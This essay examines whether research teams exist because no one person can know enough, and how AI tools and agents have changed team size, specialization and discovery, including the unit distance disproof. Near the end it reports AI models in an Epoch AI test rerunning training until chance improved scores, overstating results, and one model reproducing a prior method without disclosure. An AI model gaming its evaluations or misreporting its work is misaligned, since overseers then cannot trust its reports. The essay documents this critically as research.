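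The model can also be used to estimate how much output a team loses by dividing knowledge among its members. In the team of four, each person loses 3 to coordination. If the gain from specializing came entirely from knowledge rather than practice, one person who knew everything the four knew would produce 8 alone, compared with 5 per person in the team. The four together would still produce 20, so matching the team's speed would take more than one such person.

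Teams also make it harder for outsiders to tell who deserves credit for an idea. Jones (2021), in *The Rise of Research Teams*, argues that this is a serious problem because science rewards people through credit. The uncertainty can hold back individual careers and gives bias more influence. Heather Sarsons and colleagues found that women in economics were less likely to get tenure the more of their papers were coauthored, while men's chances hardly depended on it. Jones looks for remedies in the hard sciences, where many journals print a statement of what each author did.

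### Do large teams do a different kind of research?

Two papers can receive the same number of citations for different reasons. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) compare two such papers. One introduced self-organized criticality, a theory of how systems such as sandpiles reach the brink of an avalanche by themselves. The other reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted decades earlier. Most papers that cited the first did not cite the work it had built on, while papers that cited the condensate experiment nearly always cited earlier work as well.

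Wu and colleagues turn this difference into a number:

disruption = (x − y) / (x + y + z)

Here x is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, y is the number that cite both, and z is the number that cite only the references. The paper scores 1 if all of these later papers cite it without its references and −1 if they all cite both. If x is 7, y is 3 and z is 10, it scores 0.2.

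In 42 million papers from 1954 to 2014, average disruption fell with each additional author, dropping 70% between one author and fifty. Over the same range, it fell by 30% for patents and 50% for software projects. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Larger teams tended to build on recent, popular work, while solo authors and small teams drew more on older, less well-known ideas.

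Small teams tend to write more disruptive papers than large teams, partly because the two do different kinds of research. When Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same person had written in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter, nearly two thirds of the difference remained. But people also choose their teams to suit their projects, and a researcher may take a speculative idea to one colleague and a well-defined problem to twenty. Funding may matter too. Among papers that acknowledged money from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones, which suggests that small size alone doesn't make a team disruptive.

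Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli later questioned the measure itself, arguing that disruption scores fall automatically as reference lists get longer. In the example above, suppose that three of the seven papers that cited only the new work also cite one of its sources. Then x is 4 and y is 6, and the score drops from 0.2 to −0.1 although the discovery is the same. In their own analysis, the relationship between team size and disruption was very small, and it became positive for teams of eight or more.

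Missing data can also inflate disruption scores. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot show later work citing both the paper and its references, so a single citation is enough for a score of 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues showed in 2024 that such papers could account for much of an apparent decline in disruptive science. Their criticism was not about team size, but missing references could also distort that comparison if they are more common for solo papers. In the software data of Wu and colleagues, 69% of projects scored exactly 1. Small teams may still disrupt more, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

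Wu and colleagues also measured, independently of the disruption score, how often papers drew on surprising combinations of journals, which one would hope pooled knowledge would produce. Such combinations became more common as teams grew to between eight and ten people, then less common in larger teams, eventually falling below the level of solo authors. Wu and colleagues conclude that a paper is more likely to combine distant ideas when a few people have each worked in more than one area than when the experience is spread across a large team.

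## How teams and specialization have changed since scientists began using AI

The Kinect reduced the need for one kind of expert. Language models test the same idea much more broadly, because they can explain an unfamiliar subject, write code and draft text in almost any field. If researchers form teams and specialize because nobody can learn enough, they should do both less once they have such a tool. Researchers adopted language models quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,400 researchers in which 84% said they used AI tools.

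Knowledge seems to have become easier to reach. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found, in three large collections of preprints, that scientists who used language models wrote more papers and drew on more varied earlier literature. But scientists also use the models for work that has little to do with missing knowledge. According to OpenAI figures that Bianchini and Coroama cite, reading and learning made up more than 35% of research requests to ChatGPT in mid-2026, and writing and communication more than 30%. AI could therefore partly serve two of the five purposes of a team, pooling knowledge and providing extra hands. Only AI taking over the pooling of knowledge would show that teams are a workaround for the limits on what one person can learn.

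### Solo papers after ChatGPT

If researchers need fewer colleagues, more of them should publish alone. In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) looked for this trend in 126 million peer-reviewed papers from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications. For each of 26 fields, Matsui calculated how fast the share of solo papers changed from 2018 to 2021 and from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted the first rate from the second. A positive difference can mean that the share was rising, or only that it was falling more slowly. For example, if the share fell by 1 percentage point a year in the first period and by 0.3 in the second, the difference is +0.7.

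| Field | Change in yearly trend of solo share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Engineering | +2.5 |
| Business, management and accounting | +1.9 |
| Mathematics, psychology, computer science, decision sciences | about +1.7 |
| Physics and astronomy | 0.0 |
| Chemistry | −0.1 |
| Arts and humanities | −0.5 |

The difference was positive in 23 fields, but the share of solo papers rose in only 11. Matsui suggests that the pattern depends on what co-authors do in each field. A language model can take over writing, coding and statistics, but a chemist still needs people in the laboratory. In the arts and humanities, most people already wrote alone, so there were few co-authors to replace.

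These results hardly show a return to solo authorship. Across all fields, the share of papers with a single author fell by 7.2 points between 2018 and 2022. It then rose by 0.1 points in 2023 and fell by 0.6 and 0.3 points in the next two years, so the decline nearly stopped but the share did not recover. About half of this slowdown comes from journals entering and leaving the database. Among journals that OpenAlex covered every year from 2018 to 2024, the decline continued but slowed from 1.18 to 0.42 points a year. Engineering's 2.5-point gain shrinks to 0.65 points in these journals, and individual engineers became no more likely to publish alone.

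The timing is also a little early for AI to be the whole explanation. The decline stopped in 2023, when journals were still publishing many papers that researchers had finished before ChatGPT's release. The end of the pandemic, which had drawn people into large teams for COVID-19 research, doesn't fully explain the change either, because solo papers didn't recover most in the fields where they had dipped most. Mathematics had no dip but a large change after 2022, while chemistry had a deep dip and no recovery.

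Matsui also followed individual authors to check whether the change came only from a shift in who was publishing. An author's chance of publishing something alone in a given year had been falling by about 0.9 percentage points annually, but after 2022 it levelled off or rose. The change was at least as strong among people who had written only with others for their last 14 active years, so authors who habitually publish alone do not explain it.

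If AI had eased the burden of knowledge by supplying expertise that these authors lacked, some of them should have used it to work alone in unfamiliar areas. Instead, their solo papers were about as close to their earlier co-authored work as continuing collaborators' new papers were to theirs, and were 23% narrower in scope. Matsui compared the two groups only from 2022 onwards, so the difference in scope may not be new. Still, people seem to be doing alone part of what they used to do with others, which suggests that AI is replacing collaborators' labour more than their expertise.

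That distinction is not sharp, though. A biologist who no longer needs a statistician on a paper does without both the statistician's hours and the statistician's knowledge. Solo authors do not seem to use AI more than others, at least for writing. In every arXiv field that Matsui examined, papers with several authors had slightly more AI-modified text than solo papers. But AI help with code and analysis would not show up in the text, so this finding does not rule out AI as the cause.

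### Teams that use AI and teams that plan to

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared papers that used AI with papers that did not. They trained a language model to recognize AI use from a paper's title and abstract, then applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The model identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI. Teams on those papers had 1.33 fewer members on average than teams on the other papers.

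| Average number on a paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| Whole team | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

Junior scientists, whom Hao and colleagues define as people who have not yet led a project, account for two thirds of the missing members. This again fits the idea that AI replaces routine work better than the idea that it replaces expertise, since juniors do much of a project's routine work. For instance, a program that sorts microscope images does work that students would otherwise have done.

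Most of the AI in this study is older than ChatGPT. It consists largely of methods that researchers build into their work, such as neural networks that classify images, so we can learn little from the study about what happens when a scientist can ask a chatbot about immunology. The comparison also mixes different kinds of research. Hao and colleagues found that AI research is concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and a team that analyses an existing data set does not need the people who collected it. Such a team might have been small even without AI.

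The loss of junior members could matter later even if it saves work now, because people who never get onto a team lose a place to learn. Matsui and Bianchini and Coroama both worry about this, and it matters most for tacit knowledge, which juniors can pick up only by working alongside people who have it. Juniors who used AI went on to lead projects after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for others, but ambitious or well-supported people may be more likely to take up AI.

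Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, estimated how much of the text in 144,930 co-authored papers AI had modified. The papers appeared in the PLOS journals and the Nature Portfolio between 2020 and 2025. Papers with more AI-modified text tended to have smaller teams whose members were earlier in their careers, although the link with team size was weaker in the Nature Portfolio. Authors' English may affect the estimates, because the method can mistake some styles of writing for AI. It may also partly explain why teams were smaller. Ben-Zion and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that teams of non-native English speakers became smaller after ChatGPT's release. AI may have replaced some co-authors who were there to fix the English. Needing that help also reflects a limit on learning, but one unrelated to how far the knowledge frontier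 has moved.

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied both funded and rejected applications to a large international funding agency. They found, however, that projects that planned to use AI had larger teams, took on a wider range of tasks and devoted more of their budgets to people. These projects' results were only modestly better, and the gains were concentrated among the most successful projects.

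AI could make projects larger and author lists shorter at the same time, since eight people on one grant might publish four papers with three authors each. A project that adds AI may also need someone who understands it and people to carry out the extra experiments it suggests. Applicants with ambitious plans may ask for both AI and a large staff, in which case neither causes the other. The proposals do show that projects don't necessarily shrink when research becomes cheaper, because a team can use what it saves to attempt more.

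In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found little sign that AI has changed team size. They drew a random sample of 47,959 articles, spread evenly over six fields and the years 2010 to 2025. Teams grew by an estimated 37.3% between 2010 and 2022. After 2022, teams in subfields that had already used AI heavily before 2019 grew about as much as teams elsewhere. The estimated difference is about 1%, and the data are consistent with anything from 2% less growth to 4% more.

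This is weak evidence that AI has had no effect. ChatGPT reached every subfield at about the same time, so a subfield's use of AI before 2019 is a poor guide to how much its researchers gained from chatbots. Nee and colleagues also found no break after 2022 that was consistent across fields, but they tested the range of topics in each paper, not the number of authors. In Matsui's far larger sample, growth in authors per paper slowed or reversed in most fields.

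### More fields but fewer roles

Jones measured specialization by how rarely inventors switched fields. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide the closest equivalent for scientists since ChatGPT's release, in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and separately examined statements of who did what on 137,120 papers.

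| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in which a scientist published that year | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Scientists who published in a field new to them | 30.4% | 35.5% |
| Average pivot size | 0.226 | 0.242 |
| Papers with co-authors from different fields | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Roles per author on a paper | 4.78 | 4.56 |

The first three rows are consistent with a lighter burden of knowledge. Pivot size fell gradually from 0.236 in 2011, meaning that scientists were staying closer to their earlier work, until the trend reversed. In 2025, the share of scientists entering a new field was 23% higher than the earlier trend implied.

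Another possible explanation is that some scientists entered new fields through their co-authors' knowledge rather than their own. Zheng and colleagues count co-authored papers, whereas Jones left out team patents. The fourth row shows that scientists' co-authors also came from more fields after 2022.

To separate the two explanations, Zheng and colleagues compared scientists whose recent papers contained a lot of AI-like text with scientists whose papers contained very little. In the first group, the range of a scientist's papers depended less on the range of their co-authors' fields, and the connection weakened further after 2022. This is the study's best sign that some scientists are working across fields with help from AI instead of a colleague. However, this group already worked in more fields before ChatGPT existed. The gap between the groups then widened, so AI may have helped scientists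 who already liked to explore do more of it.

The way the sample was built may also explain part of the rise. It included only scientists with at least three papers in the biomedical archive PubMed Central between 2023 and 2025. This favours people who were unusually productive in those years, and people who write more papers tend to cover more fields. Zheng and colleagues report that the increase remains after allowing for the number of papers. Nee and colleagues reconstructed the careers of 1,316 randomly chosen authors and found a small increase in breadth. When they looked only at each person's last ten papers, the increase roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant.

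Scientists with long careers broadened most. Their pivot size rose from 0.223 to 0.256, while that of junior scientists hardly changed. This is surprising because Jones's model implies that the effects of easier learning should appear first among newcomers, as the effects of the Soviet collapse seem to have done in mathematics. Senior scientists have more freedom to change direction and know more people whose projects they can join, and neither advantage depends on learning a field more easily.

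A fall in the pivot penalty would be better evidence. If AI supplies what newcomers to a field lack, papers far from their authors' earlier work should lose less impact than they used to. None of these studies tests that, and papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations. AI may also narrow science as a whole. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI covered 4.63% less intellectual ground than an equal-sized sample of papers without it, so scientists could each work on a wider range of topics while all moving toward the same data-rich ones.

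The last row of the table, on roles, seems to contradict the others, because authors were doing fewer kinds of work on each paper. Bianchini and Coroama studied this in more detail, using 117,211 papers that *PLOS ONE* published between 2018 and 2025. The journal asks authors to state who contributed to each of 14 roles, such as software, supervision or writing the first draft. Bianchini and Coroama grouped these roles into six areas of work and compared each year with 2022, allowing for field, team size and the authors' experience.

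By 2025 the average author contributed to 0.08 fewer areas of work per paper than in 2022. In a team of ten, that is roughly equivalent to one person contributing to one fewer area. The share of team members who helped with writing fell by 2.7 percentage points, and the share who helped develop the idea and method fell by 2.6 points. Co-authors' roles also overlapped less. These changes occurred in newly formed teams, while teams in which exactly the same people had published together before divided the work as they had previously.

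These changes are small and mostly undo an earlier rise. Before adjustments, the average author worked in 3.22 areas in 2018–2019 and 3.21 in 2024–2025. The data also lack a comparison group of scientists without access to AI, so a change in how people fill in the form could produce the same result. Zheng and colleagues' data are not an independent check, since 94% of their papers with role statements also come from PLOS journals.

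Bianchini and Coroama explain the pattern by arguing that AI lets each team member do more kinds of work but gives them less reason to take part in all of them. Before AI, the person who designed a study might stay on during the analysis to explain why the team had chosen a certain variable. Now a language model can document the choices and explain the code, so that person can leave the analysis to someone else.

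If they are right, narrower roles do not mean narrower expertise. Breadth in Jones's sense is about fields, while a role is a job within one project. Someone who writes the software for papers in five fields has a narrow role but a broad range, which is consistent with both studies. This division of labor is closer to Adam Smith's account of specialization than to Jones's, and it may well persist even if the limit on learning disappears.

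### An experiment with pairs and individuals

Researchers choose whether to use AI and whom to work with, which weakens all of these comparisons. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) removed both choices in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The experiment randomly assigned participants to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day developing ideas for real product problems in their own part of the business.

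Human experts then graded the proposals. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group's average grade and that of people who worked alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0 | +0.37 |
| Working in a pair | +0.24 | +0.39 |

Working with a colleague improved the proposals of people without AI, but using AI instead improved them at least as much. Once people had AI, adding a colleague raised average quality by only 0.02, although pairs with AI were the most likely to produce one of the very best proposals. People with AI also finished sooner.

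Without AI, technical staff who worked alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff proposed commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, and both groups produced proposals that balanced the two. Extra labor could not explain this change. The AI seems to have supplied knowledge that would otherwise have come from a colleague in the other department, as one would expect if pairing technical and commercial staff is a way around the limits of what one person can know.

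However, the task was easy for AI to help with. Participants had a day to write a proposal, and nobody had to build the product or find out whether it would sell. A chemist's knowledge of which mixtures will separate on the shelf matters more at that later stage. The pairs also had not worked together before, so the experiment could not measure the value that builds up over long collaborations, which Jaravel and colleagues found to be large among inventors. On the other hand, the assistant was far weaker than the models researchers were using by late 2026.

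### Why teams might grow before they shrink

The studies conflict partly because they count different things. Matsui counts names on papers, Hosseinioun and colleagues count people in plans, and Bianchini and Coroama count jobs within a team. "Using AI" also has two meanings. In the studies by Hao and Hosseinioun and their colleagues, it mostly means making AI part of the research method. In the others, it means working at a time when chatbots are widely available.

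But even a perfect measure of team size might go up and then down, because AI can affect teams in opposite ways. The simplified version of Becker and Murphy's model can show this with one addition that is not in their work. Suppose that AI supplies the knowledge of m specialists, whom nobody has to coordinate with. In a team of n people,

output per person = h√(n + m) − c(n − 1)

where h is again available knowledge and c the cost of coordination. The best team size is now (h/2c)² − m, rounded to a whole number and never less than one. With h = 4, it changes as follows.

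| | c | m | Best team size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| AI makes coordination cheaper | 0.8 | 0 | 6 |
| AI also knows what four specialists know | 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| AI knows what six specialists know | 0.8 | 6 | 1 |

An AI assistant that only translates jargon, documents code and summarizes meetings makes it easier to work with more people, so teams grow. As the assistant becomes able to supply a larger share of what colleagues know, they become less necessary and teams shrink. Different fields could be at different stages. In a chemistry laboratory, that share might stay low for years, because much of what colleagues contribute is tacit knowledge or work at the bench.

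The model also shows why team size alone is a poor test. Either a rise or a fall would fit the idea, which makes it hard to refute. Larger teams could mean that people never needed one another's knowledge, or that AI has so far done more to ease coordination than to replace expertise.

Co-authors from other fields became more common in the biomedical papers that Zheng and colleagues studied, and the growth was faster than before ChatGPT. If AI were replacing the knowledge that researchers get from one another, these co-authors should be among the first to disappear, because they supply what a researcher is least likely to know. Easier coordination could hide some replacement here too. But up to 2025, at least in biomedicine, scientists who wanted to work across fields were still doing so largely with other people.

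## What an AI system with broad recall can do that a specialist cannot

When scientists use AI alongside colleagues, it is hard to tell whose knowledge made the difference. AI systems that do research themselves test broad recall more directly. If people miss discoveries because nobody knows enough fields, a system that knows something about nearly every field should find some of those discoveries. In May 2026 an OpenAI model did so in mathematics, although its broad knowledge was only part of the reason.

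### How a model holds many fields at once

A language model learns by predicting text. During training, software compares the model's prediction for the next word, or piece of a word, with the real one and adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. The model uses the same weights for every subject. After trillions of these adjustments, they contain whatever helped with prediction, including the knowledge of chemistry needed to predict the next line of a chemistry paper.

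Researchers can partly trace where a language model stores facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found weights in a model's middle layers that helped it recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. When they edited those weights to place the tower in Rome, the model's answers to related questions changed to match. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight if each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, and about half as much if each appears 100 times. They estimated that at two bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

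A model can also use a search tool to put a document into its context window, then work from that text much as a person would. The document is exact and may be newer than the training cutoff, while the model's recall is approximate. But a search needs a query, and specialists in Raynaud's disease could have looked up fish oil at any time if they had thought of it. The model can recall an idea from a distant field without searching for it, while working on something else.

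Broad recall matters most for connections between fields. Suppose there are 100 fields and an expert has mastered ten of them. Without help, the expert can connect 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or less than 1%. An AI system with recall of all 100 fields could in principle connect every pair.

Humanity's Last Exam gives a rough measure of how broad models have become. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. When Long Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The model had tools, so its score reflects more than recall. Jones's measure of breadth, b, counts the fields in which someone can add something new. The exam doesn't measure that, because its questions already have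 answers.

### A geometry problem solved with number theory

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős found a way to do better with a grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum works in eight directions. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 neighbours at distance 1. The number 65 is 5 × 13. Multiplying it by 17, another prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But each further prime is larger and needs a larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only as

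n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts agreed.

The conjecture is false. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ (delta) is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This gain is small and appears only when n is very large. If C were 1, Erdős's exponent would fall below 1.014 only when n had more than 10^30 digits, so drawing points on a screen would not have revealed the gain.

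The proof starts from Erdős's grid and extends it with algebraic number theory, which studies factorization in number systems larger than the whole numbers. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the proof and simplified it. Its main steps are these:

1. Treat the points of the grid as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i).
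2. Divide one of those factors by the other. The result is (3 + 4i)/5, which has length exactly 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Factors of this kind therefore supply steps of length 1 in the plane.
3. To get more steps, keep the primes fixed and move to more complicated number systems, in which the same prime splits into more and more factors. Erdős had done the reverse, keeping one number system and using more primes.
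4. Make sure that the points do not spread out so fast that the gain is lost. Results that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in the 1960s provide an endless tower of number systems in which this cost stays under control.
5. Take a bounded piece of each system, which forms a lattice in many dimensions, and project it onto the plane. The special steps still have length 1.

If the system at level f of the tower gives at most A^f points, and each point has on average at least B^f neighbours at distance 1, then n points have on average at least n^(log B/log A) neighbours each, which is a fixed positive power of n whenever B is greater than 1. If A = 100 and B = 1.1, the number of pairs at distance 1 grows at least as fast as about n^1.02. The constants in the mathematicians' simplified proof are much less favourable and raise the exponent above 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed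 increase is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

### Breadth, persistence and belief

The proof joined discrete geometry with algebraic number theory, and few people worked in both fields. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. The number theorists Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of it. The two literatures were disconnected in roughly the same way as those on Raynaud's disease and fish oil.

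Each of the nine mathematicians added comments to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and they do not credit breadth alone. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four things that a person would have needed to do to find the counterexample:

1. Spend a long time on the problem.
2. Try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it.
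3. Expect that extending the grid to other number systems would be worth the effort.
4. Know enough of the relevant number theory to see that existing results could complete the argument.

Only the last depends on breadth of knowledge, while the others concern what people choose to work on and what they believe. Tim Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it.

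Jacob Tsimerman's experience shows why knowing both fields was not enough. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems, but kept their degree, a measure of complexity, within a fixed bound. Letting the degree increase seemed daunting and likely to fail. Sawin explains that the most natural first attempt is also discouraging, because fixing one number system and taking more and more points gives exactly Erdős's old result. This is true of every number system, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help.

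Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, and noticed that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Tsimerman thinks that AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore difficult constructions for longer without being overwhelmed.

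Gowers offers a way to think about how breadth and persistence combine. Suppose that an expert could reconstruct a proof after receiving a hint k bits long. Without the hint, the expert could try every possible hint of that length, so the difficulty of the proof is roughly

2^k + t

where t is the time needed to finish once the hint is known. A ten-bit hint can be replaced by 1,024 attempts, but a 40-bit hint would take about a trillion. Broad knowledge shortens the hint, because the solver needs only to think of a result it already knows, and persistence pays for the attempts that remain. Gowers suspects that the unit distance proof needed only a short hint, such as to look for a counterexample and try number systems of increasing degree. The proof of a related conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz probably needed a much longer one, because it brought in several surprising ideas.

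Wood believes that the experts who commented on the proof could have found the counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do that. If Wood is right, the model did the work of a team with pooled knowledge, and nobody first had to realize that such a team was needed. Daniel Litt concludes that human mathematicians may have missed some good results because of the incentives to specialize.

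*OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, in Understanding AI, similarly credits both wide knowledge and persistence with strategies that will probably fail. Neither explanation requires a new kind of mathematics, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Part of the method even had a precedent, since researchers had long used the same towers of number systems to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres in many dimensions.

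One success is also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Wood points out that the result does not show how many times an AI system has wrongly claimed a proof.

### Solutions that were already in print

Sometimes a problem has already been solved, but people have forgotten the solution. In October 2025 researchers at OpenAI used GPT-5 to search for work on problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and it found published solutions to ten of them, one about twenty years old. An OpenAI executive announced that the model had solved the problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

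The finds were still useful, since they might have saved a mathematician months of repeated work. They came more from search than from recall, but broad knowledge helps with searching too. An old paper may use different terms or give the answer in passing, so a keyword search can miss it. The searcher then has to recognize that two differently worded statements mean the same thing.

The unit distance paper contains a smaller example. Alon and colleagues needed a standard bound on a quantity called the class number, and they thanked ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference. The reference was a 1989 paper about discrete subgroups, where someone working on points in a plane would be unlikely to look. The mathematicians knew several ways to prove the bound, so the model saved them time but did not supply a missing idea.

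### Why systems that had read so much had connected so little

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models, which had memorized much of what people had written, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice, say, that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. According to Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen replied in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them. Cowen was less sure by 2025.

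In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that training had produced obedient assistants that fill gaps between known facts but do not question them, according to a report on Slashdot. *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, suggests two other limitations. A model's weights are frozen after training, so the model cannot learn from its own thoughts. It also does no thinking between tasks, whereas people often have ideas then.

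As a remedy, the essay proposes a program that would repeatedly pick two ideas at random, have one model look for a link between them, have another judge the result, and save anything good for later combinations. Nearly all the links would be worthless. A store of a million ideas contains about 500 billion pairs, so even at one cent a pair, checking them all once would cost $5 billion. The essay's guess, based on the human example, is that such background thinking might make a system up to 20 times as expensive to run.

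A model can store two facts for years without connecting them, because it combines them only when something brings both into the same line of reasoning. People have the same trouble to some extent. Farmers practised selective breeding for thousands of years before Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed natural selection.

The unit distance result answers much of Patel's puzzle. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* treats it as different from earlier AI contributions because it is verifiably true, it is not trivial, people had tried and failed to get it, and the model was not built for that problem. Patel accepts it as an example of the kind of connection he had asked for. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with the mathematics educator of that name, Patel admits that he has since raised his standard.

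Cowen's explanation looks better after this result than it did in 2025. OpenAI gave the problem to its general-purpose model, which found the connection without any daydreaming. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) supports the same view. It describes a multi-agent system, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that worked on the unit distance problem after OpenAI had announced its solution. In 15 rounds of exploration, the system arrived at the same central structure and wrote a 22-page draft. Another company's model therefore also had the necessary knowledge, but the system needed time and repeated attempts to combine it. The system also kept partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next, so written notes did some of what *LLM Daydreaming* expected from a model that keeps learning.

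This test was easier than the original problem because its designers already knew that a solution was within reach, and choosing such a problem is part of the work. Asking a model probably would not have been enough in 2023 either, because models then could not sustain a long proof.

A result in mathematics does less to settle the medical side of the puzzle. Experts could check the unit distance proof by reading it, but a link between a drug and a disease remains a hypothesis until somebody runs a trial, as was done for fish oil. A model may produce far more hypotheses than people can test.

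Sanderson also distinguishes connecting existing ideas from building new ones. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem connected two large theories, of elliptic curves and of modular forms, and mathematicians had to build both before anyone could ask how they were related. The unit distance model found a connection between theories that people had already built, so its result is not evidence either way about whether broad recall would help build a new one.

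### Knowing the literature and doing the research

Many research questions, unlike mathematical conjectures, require experiments and judgement about what the results mean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a method for improving an AI model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

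On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods already available to the model. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their reports made the results look better than they were.

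Newer models then took the same test after training on data that probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None of the three models made the method work as well as its inventors had, although each had the idea from memory or from the paper.

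In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the whole process of answering a research question. They took the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate computing budget and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

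The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. The agents then dismissed these ideas after testing them on small data sets they had made or picked by hand. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on.

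This is very different from the persistence that mathematicians admired in the unit distance proof. One likely reason is that when a step in a mathematical argument fails, the model can tell that it has more to do. In open-ended research, somebody has to judge whether a weak result means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was poor. Kirgis and colleagues also found that the agents engaged only shallowly with the earlier literature, so an agent with broad recall does not necessarily use it well.

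The human graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers are a very small sample. But another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same failings. AI companies have since released stronger models, and Owen and Bye expect scores on tests like theirs to keep rising quickly.

### Theories from models and from people

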